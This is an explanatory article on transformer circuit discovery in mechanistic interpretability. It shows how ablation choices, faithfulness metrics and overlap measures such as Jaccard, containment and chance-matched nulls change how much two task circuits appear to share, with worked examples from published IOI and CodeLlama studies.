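# How ablation method and attribution thresholds change measured sharing between neural network circuits

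## Circuits, tasks and ablation

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain what a trained neural network does in terms of its internal parts. In language models, they usually study one narrow task at a time, such as naming the person who receives a gift in a short sentence, and look for the small part of the network that does it, called a circuit. They can then count the components that the circuits for two tasks share, and many papers take a high count as a sign that the model uses the same mechanism for both. The count also depends, often heavily, on how the researchers found the circuits.

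### The transformer as a graph

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information between token positions, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks, which process each position separately. After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's top prediction for the next token.

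Most circuit research uses a description of this architecture that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) set out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each position has a running total, the residual stream, which starts as the token's own vector. Every head and every MLP block takes the current total as its input, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write the output of component $i$ as

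$$y_i = f_i\Big(y_0 + \sum_{j} y_j\Big)$$

where $y_0$ is the starting vector, $f_i$ is whatever component $i$ computes, and the sum covers every component upstream of it.

Researchers can draw the model as a graph because each component's input is a sum. The input to component $i$ has a separate term for each earlier component, and each term can be treated as an edge from that component to $i$. The components are the nodes of this computational graph, and every node has an edge to every later node, however many layers lie between them. The running code has only the total, not separate edges, but the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent.

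GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model that circuit researchers have studied most, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block. Each head takes three inputs from the residual stream: a query and a key, which determine the positions it attends to, and a value, which determines what it carries over from them. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) splits each head accordingly, and later work gives each of the three inputs its own incoming edges. Counted this way, 31,320 edges run into attention heads, 1,014 into MLP blocks and 157 into the output. The total is 32,491, which matches the figure in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024). With a single input per head, it would be 11,611.

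So the size of the graph depends partly on how researchers define its nodes. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives every node a separate copy at each token position, which gives GPT-2 small more than 580,000 edges on short sentences. Other researchers split the MLP blocks into individual neurons. The five models that Li and Subramani (2026) compare in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* each have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. "The share of units in common" may therefore refer to very different units in different papers.

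### Indirect object identification

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the standard test case, indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt, from *Attribution Patching* (Nanda, 2023), is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". The correct next word is "Mary". To predict it, a model needs only to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other.

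This is the clean prompt. The corrupted prompt is the same sentence with the second "John" changed to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. Everything else the model has to work out stays the same, including the grammar, the setting and the fact that a name should come next. Any difference between the two runs must therefore come from that change.

The usual measure is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 IOI prompts, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 in favour of the right name and preferred that name 99.3 per cent of the time. A gap of 3.56 puts the odds between the two names at about 35 to 1. The right name's average probability was only 49 per cent, because the model also gives weight to words that are neither name, and the logit difference does not depend on those. Nanda points out that it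 also does not capture parts of the model that only establish that a name is due, since these should raise both logits equally and cancel out. An IOI circuit found with this measure is therefore a circuit for choosing between two names, and may include none of the parts that lead the model to produce a name.

Papers that call their task IOI corrupt the prompt in different ways. Hanna and colleagues replace the second "John" with a third name, such as "Sally". The prompt then gives no basis for choosing between John and Mary, so the logit difference falls to around zero instead of changing sign. Wang and colleagues put three unrelated names into the sentence.

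### Ablation

Researchers use ablation to learn which parts of a network matter for a task. An activation is the vector that a component produces on a particular prompt. In an ablation, the researcher replaces one or more activations while the model is running, lets the rest of the computation continue, and checks how the output changes. The replacement may be zero, an average over many prompts, or the value that the same component produced on the corrupted prompt. If the logit difference falls sharply, the model was relying on information in the original activation. If it doesn't change, the simplest interpretation is that the model wasn't relying on that information, though other components may have compensated for the loss.

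Wang and colleagues found a few heads late in GPT-2 small that attend to the recipient's name and copy it to the output. One is head 9 in layer 9, or 9.9 for short. Some heads in layers 7 and 8 act on 9.9's query to suppress its attention to the repeated name. Suppose a researcher wants to know how much one of these earlier heads matters.

One option is to ablate the node by replacing the upstream head's entire output. The change enters the residual stream and reaches every later component, including 9.9. The other option is to ablate a single edge, such as the one from the upstream head to the query of 9.9. Only that query then receives the replacement value, and every other component still receives the original output directly. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, note that node ablation affects many causal pathways at once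 and may have unintended side effects. Edge ablation is more specific, but it removes only the direct path, so the upstream head can still influence 9.9 through a component between them.

Hanna and colleagues write the edge version as a formula. For each edge from $u$ to $v$ let $i_{uv}$ be 1 if the edge stays and 0 if the researcher cuts it. The input to node $v$ is then

$$\sum_{u} \big[\, i_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\, z'_u \,\big]$$

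with $z'_u$ the output of $u$ on the corrupted prompt and $z_u$ its output in the current run. (That second quantity may itself have shifted, if the researcher has cut edges further upstream.) Keep every edge and this is an ordinary run on the clean prompt. Cut every edge and it amounts to a run on the corrupted one. A circuit is a choice of ones and zeros somewhere in between, nearly always with far more zeros.

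Miller and colleagues observe that two nodes can each be important even when the edge between them is not. The circuits for two tasks could therefore consist of exactly the same heads but share few or no edges.

### Faithfulness

Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by measuring its faithfulness, which is how much of the model's original behaviour remains on clean prompts when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Wang and colleagues measured the remaining logit difference as a fraction of the full model's. Their IOI circuit, which contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, recovered 87 per cent.

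Hanna and colleagues normalise differently. If the full model scores $b$ on clean prompts and $b'$ on corrupted ones, and the circuit scores $m$, its faithfulness is

$$\frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

which is 1 when the circuit matches the full model and 0 when it does no better than the corrupted run. The two definitions agree when $b'$ is zero, as it roughly is with a third name in the prompt. With John and Mary swapped they come apart. Take a model that scores 3.5 on clean prompts and −3.5 on corrupted ones, and a circuit that scores 2.1. Its faithfulness is 60 per cent by the simple ratio and 80 per cent by the normalised one.

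The score is also less stable than a single percentage suggests. Miller and colleagues re-tested the IOI circuit by ablating edges instead of nodes, which suits a circuit that Wang and colleagues had specified by its edges. The median score was well above 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name by more than the full model did. Scores also varied widely across prompts, so a circuit could match the model on average but miss it badly on many individual prompts. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of this kind, states that circuit metrics are largely unstandardised and that papers often define faithfulness ad hoc.

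### How researchers find a circuit

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand, working back from the output one group of heads at a time. Conmy and colleagues wrote the common practice down as a procedure and automated its slowest part. With some variation, the procedure is as follows.

1. Choose the prompts. The researcher collects clean prompts that bring out the behaviour, pairs them with corrupted ones, and picks a measure such as the logit difference.
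2. Intervene. This means settling on a graph (heads or neurons, nodes or edges), on the value that will replace an activation, and on whether to put corrupted values into a clean run or clean values into a corrupted run.
3. Score. Each node or edge gets a number for how much the intervention on it changes the measure. Testing the edges of GPT-2 small one at a time takes over 32,000 runs, so many researchers use gradients to estimate all the effects together, from two forward passes and one backward pass.
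4. Apply a cutoff. The researcher keeps whatever scores above some threshold, or the top so many, and calls the result the circuit.

Some methods combine scoring edges with choosing which to keep. ACDC, an algorithm by Conmy and colleagues, starts at the output and works backwards, deleting each edge whose removal changes the model's predictions by less than a set amount. It therefore scores each edge in a network that already lacks the edges deleted earlier. On a task where the model must give a year later than a given one, ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. A method by Bhaskar and colleagues learns which edges to keep all at once, with a target for how few should remain.

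There is no natural cutoff for how many edges a circuit should include. Hanna and colleagues aim for circuits with 1 to 2 per cent of the edges, roughly 325 to 650 in GPT-2 small, that recover at least 85 per cent of performance. Those targets are sensible, but others would be reasonable too. Faithfulness does not determine the size either. On IOI, Bhaskar and colleagues found a circuit with 1.2 per cent of the edges that was as faithful as one from ACDC with 3.2 per cent. The measured sharing between IOI and another task could differ considerably depending on which of these two circuits is used.

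### Why compare two circuits

People measure overlap between circuits for two reasons. The first is to learn whether understanding one task helps with the next. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) argue in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* that it does if a model reuses general mechanisms, but that if the model handles every task in its own way, a full set of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself. The second is to predict the side effects of editing a model. *Reforming the Mechanism* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on one reasoning pattern disturbs another more when their circuits are more alike.

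Merullo and colleagues compared IOI with a task in which the model reads a list of coloured objects and has to give the colour of one of them. In GPT-2 medium, which is larger than GPT-2 small, they found that the two circuits shared 25 of 32 attention heads, or 78 per cent. That figure depends on how they found and compared the circuits. They kept the top 2 per cent of heads at each stage of the search, replaced activations with values from other prompts, and intervened only on attention heads, so no MLP block could enter either circuit. They say they have no exact solution to the problem of quantifying overlap.

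Each circuit depends on these choices, and so does the overlap between circuits. Using the same method for both tasks can make this problem worse rather than cancel it out. An ablation that damages general-purpose components will give them high scores on both tasks, which raises the overlap whether or not the tasks are specifically related. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) calls overlap across tasks "established evidence of shared computation". Li and Subramani object that a component may appear in two circuits because the tasks use the same algorithm, or because the model needs that component for everything. How much of a measured overlap comes from the network and how much from the method, and when does the network's part show that two tasks share a mechanism?

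## Measures of overlap between two circuits

Suppose one task's circuit has 10 attention heads, another's has 40, and the larger circuit contains all 10 heads of the smaller one. Dividing the number of shared heads by the size of the smaller circuit gives an overlap of 100 per cent. Dividing it by the number of distinct heads in the two circuits combined gives 25 per cent. Researchers use both measures and often call both "overlap".

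### Jaccard overlap and containment

The 25 per cent is the Jaccard overlap, or intersection over union. The 100 per cent is containment, or intersection over minimum. For circuits $A$ and $B$,

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|},\qquad C(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{\min(|A|,|B|)}$$

where $|A|$ is the number of units in $A$, $A\cap B$ is the set of units in both circuits, and $A\cup B$ is the set of units in at least one. Jaccard reaches 1 only when the circuits are identical. Containment reaches 1 whenever one circuit lies wholly inside the other.

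Two circuits of 25 heads each that share 10 have 40 distinct heads between them, so their Jaccard is again 0.25, but their containment is 0.4 instead of 1. A reader can't tell from Jaccard alone whether a small circuit sits inside a large one or two circuits of equal size mostly differ.

Unequal sizes also put a ceiling on Jaccard. The shared units can't outnumber the smaller circuit, and the union is at least as big as the larger circuit, so

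$$J(A,B)\le\frac{\min(|A|,|B|)}{\max(|A|,|B|)}$$

If one circuit has 1 per cent of a model's edges and another has 3 per cent, their Jaccard index can't exceed 0.33, however closely related the tasks are. If the circuits are the same size, the maximum is 1, and either the Jaccard index $J$ or the containment $C$ can be calculated from the other: $J = C/(2-C)$. Two circuits of equal size that share half their units have a containment of 0.5 and a Jaccard index of 0.33. A paper that reports containment will therefore usually give a higher figure than one that reports the Jaccard index for the same data.

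Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, report both Jaccard overlap and containment. They trained a small transformer on ten string-editing operations, such as copying a string, reversing it, or swapping its first and last symbols, and found a circuit of individual activations for each. Most pairs of circuits had a Jaccard overlap between 0.20 and 0.30. For the reversing, swapping and shifting circuits, it was 0.36 to 0.42, with containment around 0.60. The copy circuit was the smallest of the ten and lay largely inside the others, which a reader could miss from Jaccard overlap alone.

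Containment has the opposite weakness, because a large enough circuit will contain much of another circuit by chance. The circuit for prepending one string to another kept 39 per cent of the model's activations, so it would contain, on average, 39 per cent of a random set of activations.

### The overlap that chance would produce

Let a network have $N$ units, and let two circuits keep fractions $p$ and $q$ of them, chosen at random and independently. The first circuit has $pN$ units, and each has probability $q$ of also being in the second, so the expected number of shared units is $pqN$. The union then has about $pN + qN - pqN$ units. Dividing one by the other gives

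$$\mathbb{E}[J]\approx\frac{pq}{p+q-pq}$$

For two circuits of equal density $p$, the Jaccard overlap expected by chance is $p/(2-p)$. This is about 0.005 when each circuit keeps 1 per cent of the units, 0.053 at 10 per cent and 0.18 at 30 per cent. The containment expected by chance equals the density of the larger circuit.

The Jaccard formula is approximate because the average of a ratio differs slightly from the ratio of the averages. For small circuits the exact calculation is easy enough. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, use it for sets of $n = 10$ heads out of $k$. The probability that two random sets share exactly $x$ heads is

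$$P(X=x)=\frac{\binom{n}{x}\binom{k-n}{n-x}}{\binom{k}{n}}$$

and summing the upper tail gives a p-value for the observed overlap. Their models had learned during training to switch from English to French or German after a three-word Latin phrase. For each language, Lasnier and colleagues compared the ten heads that mattered most for the trigger with the ten that mattered most for ordinary text in that language. The Jaccard overlap was between 0.18 and 0.43 across three model sizes, or three to six heads in common. Chance would give less than 0.01, and random sets would share five or more heads less than once in a million draws. (Ecologists use the same index to compare where two species occur, and *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* likewise tests it against a null model of independence.)

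An overlap figure is harder to compare with chance when the circuits are large. Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024), in *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing*, learned masks over the individual parameters of GPT-2 for tasks that included grammar, category membership ("a cat is a kind of animal") and questions about risk aversion. Masks that kept 5 per cent of the parameters overlapped by 13 to 18 per cent, against 5 per cent for random masks. When the masks kept half the parameters, the overlap was 58 to 61 per cent, against 50 per cent for random masks. These are containment figures, since the masks in each comparison have the same size.

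Which masks appear more alike depends on how the overlap is corrected for chance. The 5 per cent masks overlap 2.6 to 3.6 times as much as random ones, and the 50 per cent masks only about 1.2 times as much. But this ratio can reach 20 for 5 per cent masks and only 2 for 50 per cent masks. Another reasonable correction measures how much of the distance from chance to complete overlap the masks cover. The 5 per cent masks cover 8 to 14 per cent of that distance and the 50 per cent masks 16 to 22 per cent, which reverses the ranking. Readers can make such comparisons only if a paper gives the circuit sizes along with the overlap.

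### Circuits that favour one kind of component

These chance levels assume that every unit is equally likely to enter a circuit, but real circuits include some kinds of unit far more often than others. Li and Subramani found that MLP blocks make up about 4 per cent of the heads and MLP blocks combined in Llama-3.2-3B, but as much as 41 per cent of a circuit. Two circuits that each include most of the few MLP blocks must share many of them, whatever the tasks are.

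In a hypothetical network with 200 heads and 20 MLP blocks, two circuits each consist of 16 MLP blocks and 6 heads, a tenth of all units. The uniform null predicts 2.2 shared units and a Jaccard overlap of 0.05. Drawing each circuit's MLP blocks at random from the 20 available and its heads at random from the 200 instead gives an average of $16\times16/20 = 12.8$ shared MLP blocks and $6\times6/200 = 0.18$ shared heads, for a Jaccard overlap of about 0.42. A researcher who observed 0.42 and compared it with 0.05 would report an eightfold excess, even though random selection within each unit type produces the same overlap.

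The second calculation is a composition-matched null. It draws random circuits with the same number of units of each type as the real ones. If there are $N_t$ units of type $t$, and the two circuits contain $a_t$ and $b_t$ of them, the expected number shared is

$$\sum_t \frac{a_t\,b_t}{N_t}$$

Li and Subramani use the same kind of matching to compare the damage from ablating a circuit with the damage from ablating a random set of the same size and mix of components. They draw the random set from outside the circuit, but for an overlap null it should come from the whole network, because a set drawn from outside the circuit could never share units with it. In the two Gemma 2 models they tested, where circuits consist almost entirely of MLP blocks, the correction is even larger than in the invented example.

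An uneven composition doesn't always matter, though. The 5 per cent masks of Ge and colleagues kept about 37 per cent of the parameters in LayerNorm, the rescaling steps between a transformer's blocks, but only 4 or 5 per cent of those in attention and MLP layers. (Ge and colleagues describe these figures as shares of the circuit, but the figures for the 50 per cent masks add up to more than 100 per cent, so they must be shares of each layer type.) LayerNorm holds well under a tenth of one per cent of GPT-2's parameters, so this imbalance barely changes the expected overlap.

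If masks favour certain layers, the overlap expected by chance could be much higher. If two unrelated masks both drew all their parameters from the same third of the network, each would keep 15 per cent of that third, and they would overlap by 15 per cent. That is in the middle of the range Ge and colleagues observed, and their comparison with random masks doesn't rule out this explanation.

Lasnier and colleagues' result holds up under a similar check. In their 8-billion-parameter model, the trigger heads are mostly in the upper third of the network. Drawing both random sets from that third would roughly triple the expected Jaccard overlap, but it would still be below 0.03, compared with observed values of 0.33 and 0.43 for that model.

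Researchers have to judge how many properties of the circuits the null should match. Measured overlap is less likely to exceed a null matched on type, layer and number of connections, but such a null may also count as chance some of the sharing that the researcher wants to detect. For example, two tasks might both use the late MLP blocks because they have a step in common, and matching on layer would treat that overlap as chance. No null can help if both circuits contain nearly every MLP block, because their overlap in MLP blocks then has to be close to complete and can't be evidence for or against a relation between the tasks.

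### What "shared" can mean

An overlap well above a good null establishes only that the same units appear in both circuits. People often also infer that the units do the same job in both tasks, or that they serve these two tasks in particular rather than everything the model does. These claims need different evidence, and any of them can be false while another is true.

Mondorf and colleagues found that the circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting have some of the highest overlaps in their study, but perform worse on one another's tasks than other circuits do. They also found that the circuit for repeating a string gets 90 per cent of copying problems right, while the copy circuit can't repeat strings. Overlap can't show this asymmetry because it is the same in both directions.

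*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) measures structural overlap with Jaccard similarity on edges, and defines functional overlap as one task's circuit reproducing the model's behaviour on another task. Two circuits with few edges in common may still overlap functionally. Measured functional overlap also depends on which output tokens are scored. When Mondorf and colleagues tested their copy circuit on the swapping task, its faithfulness averaged 0.64 over all output tokens, most of which are the same whether the model copies or swaps. On the tokens that differ, its faithfulness was 0.01.

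Circuits that perform the same task can also have little overlap. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared circuits from ACDC, which tests edges one at a time, with circuits of the same size from a gradient-based method. The Jaccard overlap between the two methods' circuits was 0.60 in a model with 70 million parameters and 0.28 in one with 1.4 billion. Neither method's circuits worked consistently better on the kind of input used to find them than on other kinds, and the paper concludes that many different sets of edges can implement one function. If that's right, a low overlap between two tasks is weak evidence that the model handles them differently. Complete overlap is an unrealistic standard, since even a single task's circuit changes when researchers extract it again from other prompts.

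Showing that an overlap is specific to two tasks requires a comparison with other tasks. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B, including addition, Boolean logic, IOI and science questions, and found 17 units common to all six. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One head mostly attended to the start-of-text marker, giving it 7.9 times as much attention as the rest of the prompt. The other two attended to the relevant words whatever the task. Any two of these tasks therefore share at least 17 units, but those units are very little evidence of a connection specific to that pair. Researchers can test directly whether a circuit is specific to its task by ablating it while the model performs another task.

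A shared answer format is a subtler source of overlap. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found that some attention heads that mattered for a symbolic task also mattered for a version in ordinary language. Both versions ended in yes or no, so, as the paper notes, the comparison can't show whether the shared heads weigh the evidence or process the answer.

### Published figures on a common scale

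Most papers report only one of the two measures, but readers can often calculate the other from the counts. The chance column assumes that every unit is equally likely to be chosen.

| Comparison | Jaccard | Containment | Jaccard by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merullo and colleagues: heads for IOI and Colored Objects | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.04 |
| Bhaskar and colleagues: edges for two prompt styles | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.0002 |
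| Ge and colleagues: 5% parameter masks | 0.07–0.10 | 0.13–0.18 | 0.03 |
| Ge and colleagues: 50% parameter masks | 0.41–0.44 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.33 |
| Lasnier and colleagues: heads for trigger and language | 0.18–0.43 | 0.30–0.60 | under 0.01 |

The raw Jaccard figures are misleading here. The 50 per cent masks have a higher overlap than Bhaskar and colleagues' two CodeLlama circuits, but the masks' overlap is barely above chance, while the CodeLlama circuits' overlap is more than a thousand times the chance level.

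### Merullo and colleagues: IOI and Colored Objects

The 2023 comparison in GPT-2 medium has the highest overlap in the table. In the Colored Objects task, the model has to name the colour of one of three listed objects. Merullo and colleagues used path patching, a form of resample ablation. They replaced a head's activation with the value it had produced on a matched prompt, and let the change reach only chosen later components.

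The reported overlap between the IOI and Colored Objects circuits in GPT-2 medium is 25 of 32 heads, or 78 per cent. Four heads are only in the IOI circuit: three inhibition heads, which steer later heads away from the repeated name, and one negative mover head, which lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. Three heads are only in the Colored Objects circuit, and they gather information about the object in the question. Since 25, 4 and 3 add up to 32, the denominator is the union of the two circuits and the 78 per cent is a Jaccard overlap. The circuits have 29 and 28 heads, so containment, the shared fraction of the smaller circuit, is 89 per cent. Random circuits of those sizes, drawn from the model's 384 heads, would share about two.

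That settles whether the same heads appear, at least for this method. Merullo and colleagues then intervened on the heads to test whether they do the same job. Before the intervention, GPT-2 medium always named one of the three colours in the question but chose the right one only 49.6 per cent of the time. The three inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours and didn't help. When the researchers forced these heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent.

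The jump in accuracy is weaker evidence of a shared circuit than it appears, because the researchers had to know the right answer to decide where the heads should attend. Redirecting the negative mover head alone raised accuracy to 78.1 per cent. That head makes the model less likely to output whatever it attends to, so redirecting it would help whether or not the tasks share a circuit. The downstream effects are better evidence. The mover heads, which copy a word from the prompt to the output, attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer. Inhibition heads have the same effect on mover heads in IOI. This shows that the mover heads respond to the same signal in both tasks, which counting shared heads could not have shown.

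Circuits for other tasks can help show whether these heads are specific to IOI and Colored Objects. Merullo and colleagues also found circuits for choosing a later year and naming a country's capital. The year circuit shared 3 of its 18 components with IOI and 4 with Colored Objects, and the capitals circuit shared 4 of its 16 with both. These figures of 17 to 25 per cent aren't directly comparable with the 78 per cent overlap between IOI and Colored Objects, because they are shares of one circuit, not of the union. Also, half or more of the components in the two new circuits are MLP blocks, which could not have matched anything in the heads-only circuits for IOI and Colored Objects. Counting only heads, the year circuit shares 3 or 4 of its 9, and the capitals circuit shares 4 of its 7.

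With so few heads, the percentages are rough, but some of the 25 shared heads clearly do general work such as copying. Heads that appear in three of the four tasks support Merullo and colleagues' argument that models reuse general-purpose parts, but they would be poor evidence that IOI and Colored Objects are specially related.

The overlap also didn't carry over to bigger models. For GPT-2 large and GPT-2 XL, Merullo and colleagues compared only the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the output. The two tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 large and none in GPT-2 XL. But five of the top ten IOI heads in GPT-2 XL behaved as mover or negative mover heads on both tasks. The Jaccard overlap of zero in GPT-2 XL therefore means that the top ten heads were different for each task, but the model may or may not work differently on them.

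### Bhaskar and colleagues: two ways of prompting CodeLlama

In 2024, Bhaskar and colleagues compared two circuits in CodeLlama-13B for evaluating expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". The prompt contained an instruction for one circuit and three worked examples for the other. The circuits had 1,041 and 1,464 edges out of 3,872,820, and they shared 653.

Bhaskar and colleagues report the shared edges as 62.7 per cent of the sparser circuit, which is a measure of containment. The Jaccard overlap is 0.35, and it could not have exceeded 0.71 because the circuits differ in size. They also report over 1,700 times as many shared edges as expected by chance. The published counts give a ratio of about 1,660, since random circuits of these sizes would share 0.4 of an edge on average.

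A multiple that large depends heavily on the uniform null, which treats every edge as equally likely. If both circuits could only draw on the same 1 per cent of edges, chance would give about 39 shared edges, still far fewer than 653. If they could only draw on the same 0.1 per cent, chance would give about 390, and 653 would be only 1.7 times as many. The overlap is therefore probably real, but its size relative to chance depends on an assumption that nobody has checked for this model.

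Running the circuits gives better evidence. With everything except the 653 shared edges resample-ablated, the model got 72.5 per cent of the instruction prompts right and 68.25 per cent of the prompts with examples. The full model scored 82 and 89.25 per cent, and guessing would give about 50. Each full circuit also scored about 75 per cent on the other kind of prompt. The shared edges therefore account for a good part of the model's above-chance accuracy in both settings, though less of it when the prompts include examples.

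But both prompts pose the same problem and call for the same answers, True or False, so sharing is less surprising here than between IOI and Colored Objects. Some of the 653 edges may only help the model produce one of those two words. Bhaskar and colleagues didn't extract a circuit for an unrelated task in CodeLlama, so we also can't rule out that many of these edges would appear in any circuit from that model.

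## Zero, mean and resample ablation

In a true-or-false task, a component might do nothing except raise the logits of "True" and "False" by the same amount on every prompt. If a researcher replaces its output with zeros (zero ablation), the model may stop giving either word, and the component is included in the circuit. If the researcher instead uses the component's average output over similar prompts (mean ablation), nothing changes and the component is left out. The circuits for two tasks that both rely on components like this will therefore overlap more under zero ablation than under mean ablation, even though the network is the same.

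### What each replacement removes

Let $z(x)$ be a component's output on prompt $x$, and $\tilde z$ the value that a researcher puts in its place. The three standard replacements are

$$\tilde z_{\text{zero}} = 0,\qquad \tilde z_{\text{mean}} = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim R}\,[z(x')],\qquad \tilde z_{\text{resample}} = z(x')$$

where $R$ is a reference set of prompts, and the $x'$ in resample ablation is a single other prompt.

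Zero ablation removes a component's whole output, including any constant part that it adds to the residual stream on every prompt. Later layers were trained with that constant part present, so removing it can disrupt a task even if the component carries no information about the prompt.

Zero also has no special meaning inside the network, a point that Miller and colleagues take from earlier work. Suppose two heads in the same layer each add a fixed vector to the residual stream. Moving the first head's vector to the second head would not change the model's outputs, because later components read only the sum, but it would change the effect of zero-ablating either head. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different zero-ablation circuits. Mean and resample ablation give the same results before and after the move.

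Mean ablation removes whatever varies across the reference set and keeps whatever is constant over it. For IOI, Wang and colleagues took a separate average at each token position, which preserves any signal that depends only on the position. Averaging over positions as well would remove that signal. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's faithfulness rose steadily as the average covered more prompts, possibly because an average over a handful of prompts still carries traces of their particular names.

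Resample ablation removes only the information that differs between the original prompt and a corrupted one, so its result depends on which corrupted prompt is used. Suppose the original prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and a component detects only whether a name is repeated. If the corrupted prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary", a name is still repeated, so the component's output stays the same and resampling it has no effect. If the corrupted prompt uses "Sally" instead, no name is repeated, and resampling the same component may have an effect.

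Some researchers resample activations from a matched prompt, which is also called interchange or counterfactual ablation. Others use a random prompt from the same task.

Resampling also adds information from the corrupted prompt. Miller and colleagues tested the language model Pythia-2.8B on whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Accuracy was about 33 per cent with the whole model mean-ablated, the level expected from guessing. It was zero with the whole model resample-ablated, because the model confidently gave the answer to the corrupted prompt, which always named an athlete from a different sport.

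### An invented example

In an invented network, tasks A and B both use two components, $g_1$ and $g_2$, whose outputs never change. Both also use $s$, whose output varies with some feature of the prompt, such as which word occurs twice. Task A has two components of its own, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and task B has $b_1$ and $b_2$. The outputs of these four also vary. A component is part of a task's circuit if replacing its output changes the network's answers on that task.

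| Replacement | Circuit for A | Circuit for B | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $g_1, g_2, s, a_1, a_2$ | $g_1, g_2, s, b_1, b_2$ | 3/7 |
| Mean | $s, a_1, a_2$ | $s, b_1, b_2$ | 1/5 |
| Resample, from prompts that leave $s$'s variable unchanged | $a_1, a_2$ | $b_1, b_2$ | 0 |

The overlap falls from 43 per cent to 20 per cent to zero, although no component has changed what it does. The zero in the last row is the most misleading of the three figures because the tasks do share a processor. The overlap would also be zero if only one task's corrupted prompts left that variable unchanged, because $s$ would then appear in only one circuit.

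The example can be extended with a component $t$ that both tasks need. It outputs +1 on every prompt for task A and −1 on every prompt for task B, so later components can use it to distinguish the tasks. Zero ablation puts $t$ in both circuits, so their overlap is 4/8.

With mean ablation, the result depends on the reference set. If the researcher pools prompts from both tasks, the mean of $t$ is 0, a value it never produces. Replacing its output with 0 damages performance on both tasks, so $t$ enters both circuits and the overlap is 2/6. If the researcher uses a separate mean for each task, the replacement equals $t$'s normal output, so $t$ drops out of both circuits and the overlap returns to 1/5. The pooled mean therefore makes the tasks look more alike by adding $t$, the one component that distinguishes between them, to both circuits.

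Zero ablation can also give a lower figure than mean ablation. If A and B had separate constant suppliers, $g_A$ and $g_B$, instead of sharing $g_1$ and $g_2$, then zero ablation (leaving out $t$) would give 1/7 and mean ablation 1/5. The direction of the change depends on whether the constant signals come from the same components in both tasks, which researchers usually don't know in advance.

Miller and colleagues describe a working model with a component like $g_1$. They used Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the correct circuit is known. Their program reads a string of characters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge runs from the input to the model's only active attention head, which uses only the token positions from that edge. These positions are the same in every string of a given length.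 The edge therefore belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which removes the positions, but can be left out under resample ablation, which replaces them with identical ones.

This had caused a problem when Conmy and colleagues used the model to evaluate three automatic search methods. Their reference circuit listed the edges that zero ablation requires, but all three methods used resample ablation or an approximation to it, so they scored lower for omitting an edge that resample ablation can't detect. Miller and colleagues revised the reference circuit for resample ablation and adapted two of the methods to score edges rather than nodes. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly.

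### Optimal ablation

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two ways a replacement can hurt a model. In deletion, the model loses information about the prompt that it needed. In spoofing, the new value carries information of its own, which either makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or conflicts with everything else the model has computed. The sports result is the first kind of spoofing. Setting $t$ to 0 is the second kind, since later components never received that value in training.

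To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, Li and Janson replace the component's output with the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\,\mathcal{L}\big(M(x;a),\,M(x)\big)\,\big]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's normal output, $M(x;a)$ is its output with the component fixed at $a$, $D$ is the set of prompts for the task, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two outputs are. Because $a^*$ has no formula, gradient descent starts from the task mean and improves it.

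No replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average than $a^*$. Zero and the mean are both constants, and $a^*$ is defined as the constant that does the least damage on average. A value resampled from a random prompt is a randomly chosen constant, so its expected damage is an average over constants and can't be lower than that of the best one. This argument doesn't apply to resampling from a matched prompt, because the matched prompt depends on the original. The two prompts usually share most of their words, so the resampled value can carry useful information about those words.

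Li and Janson ablated the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small one at a time on IOI. Their matched prompts had three unrelated names.

| Replacement | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of damage from this one, median component | Rank correlation with matched resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample, random prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
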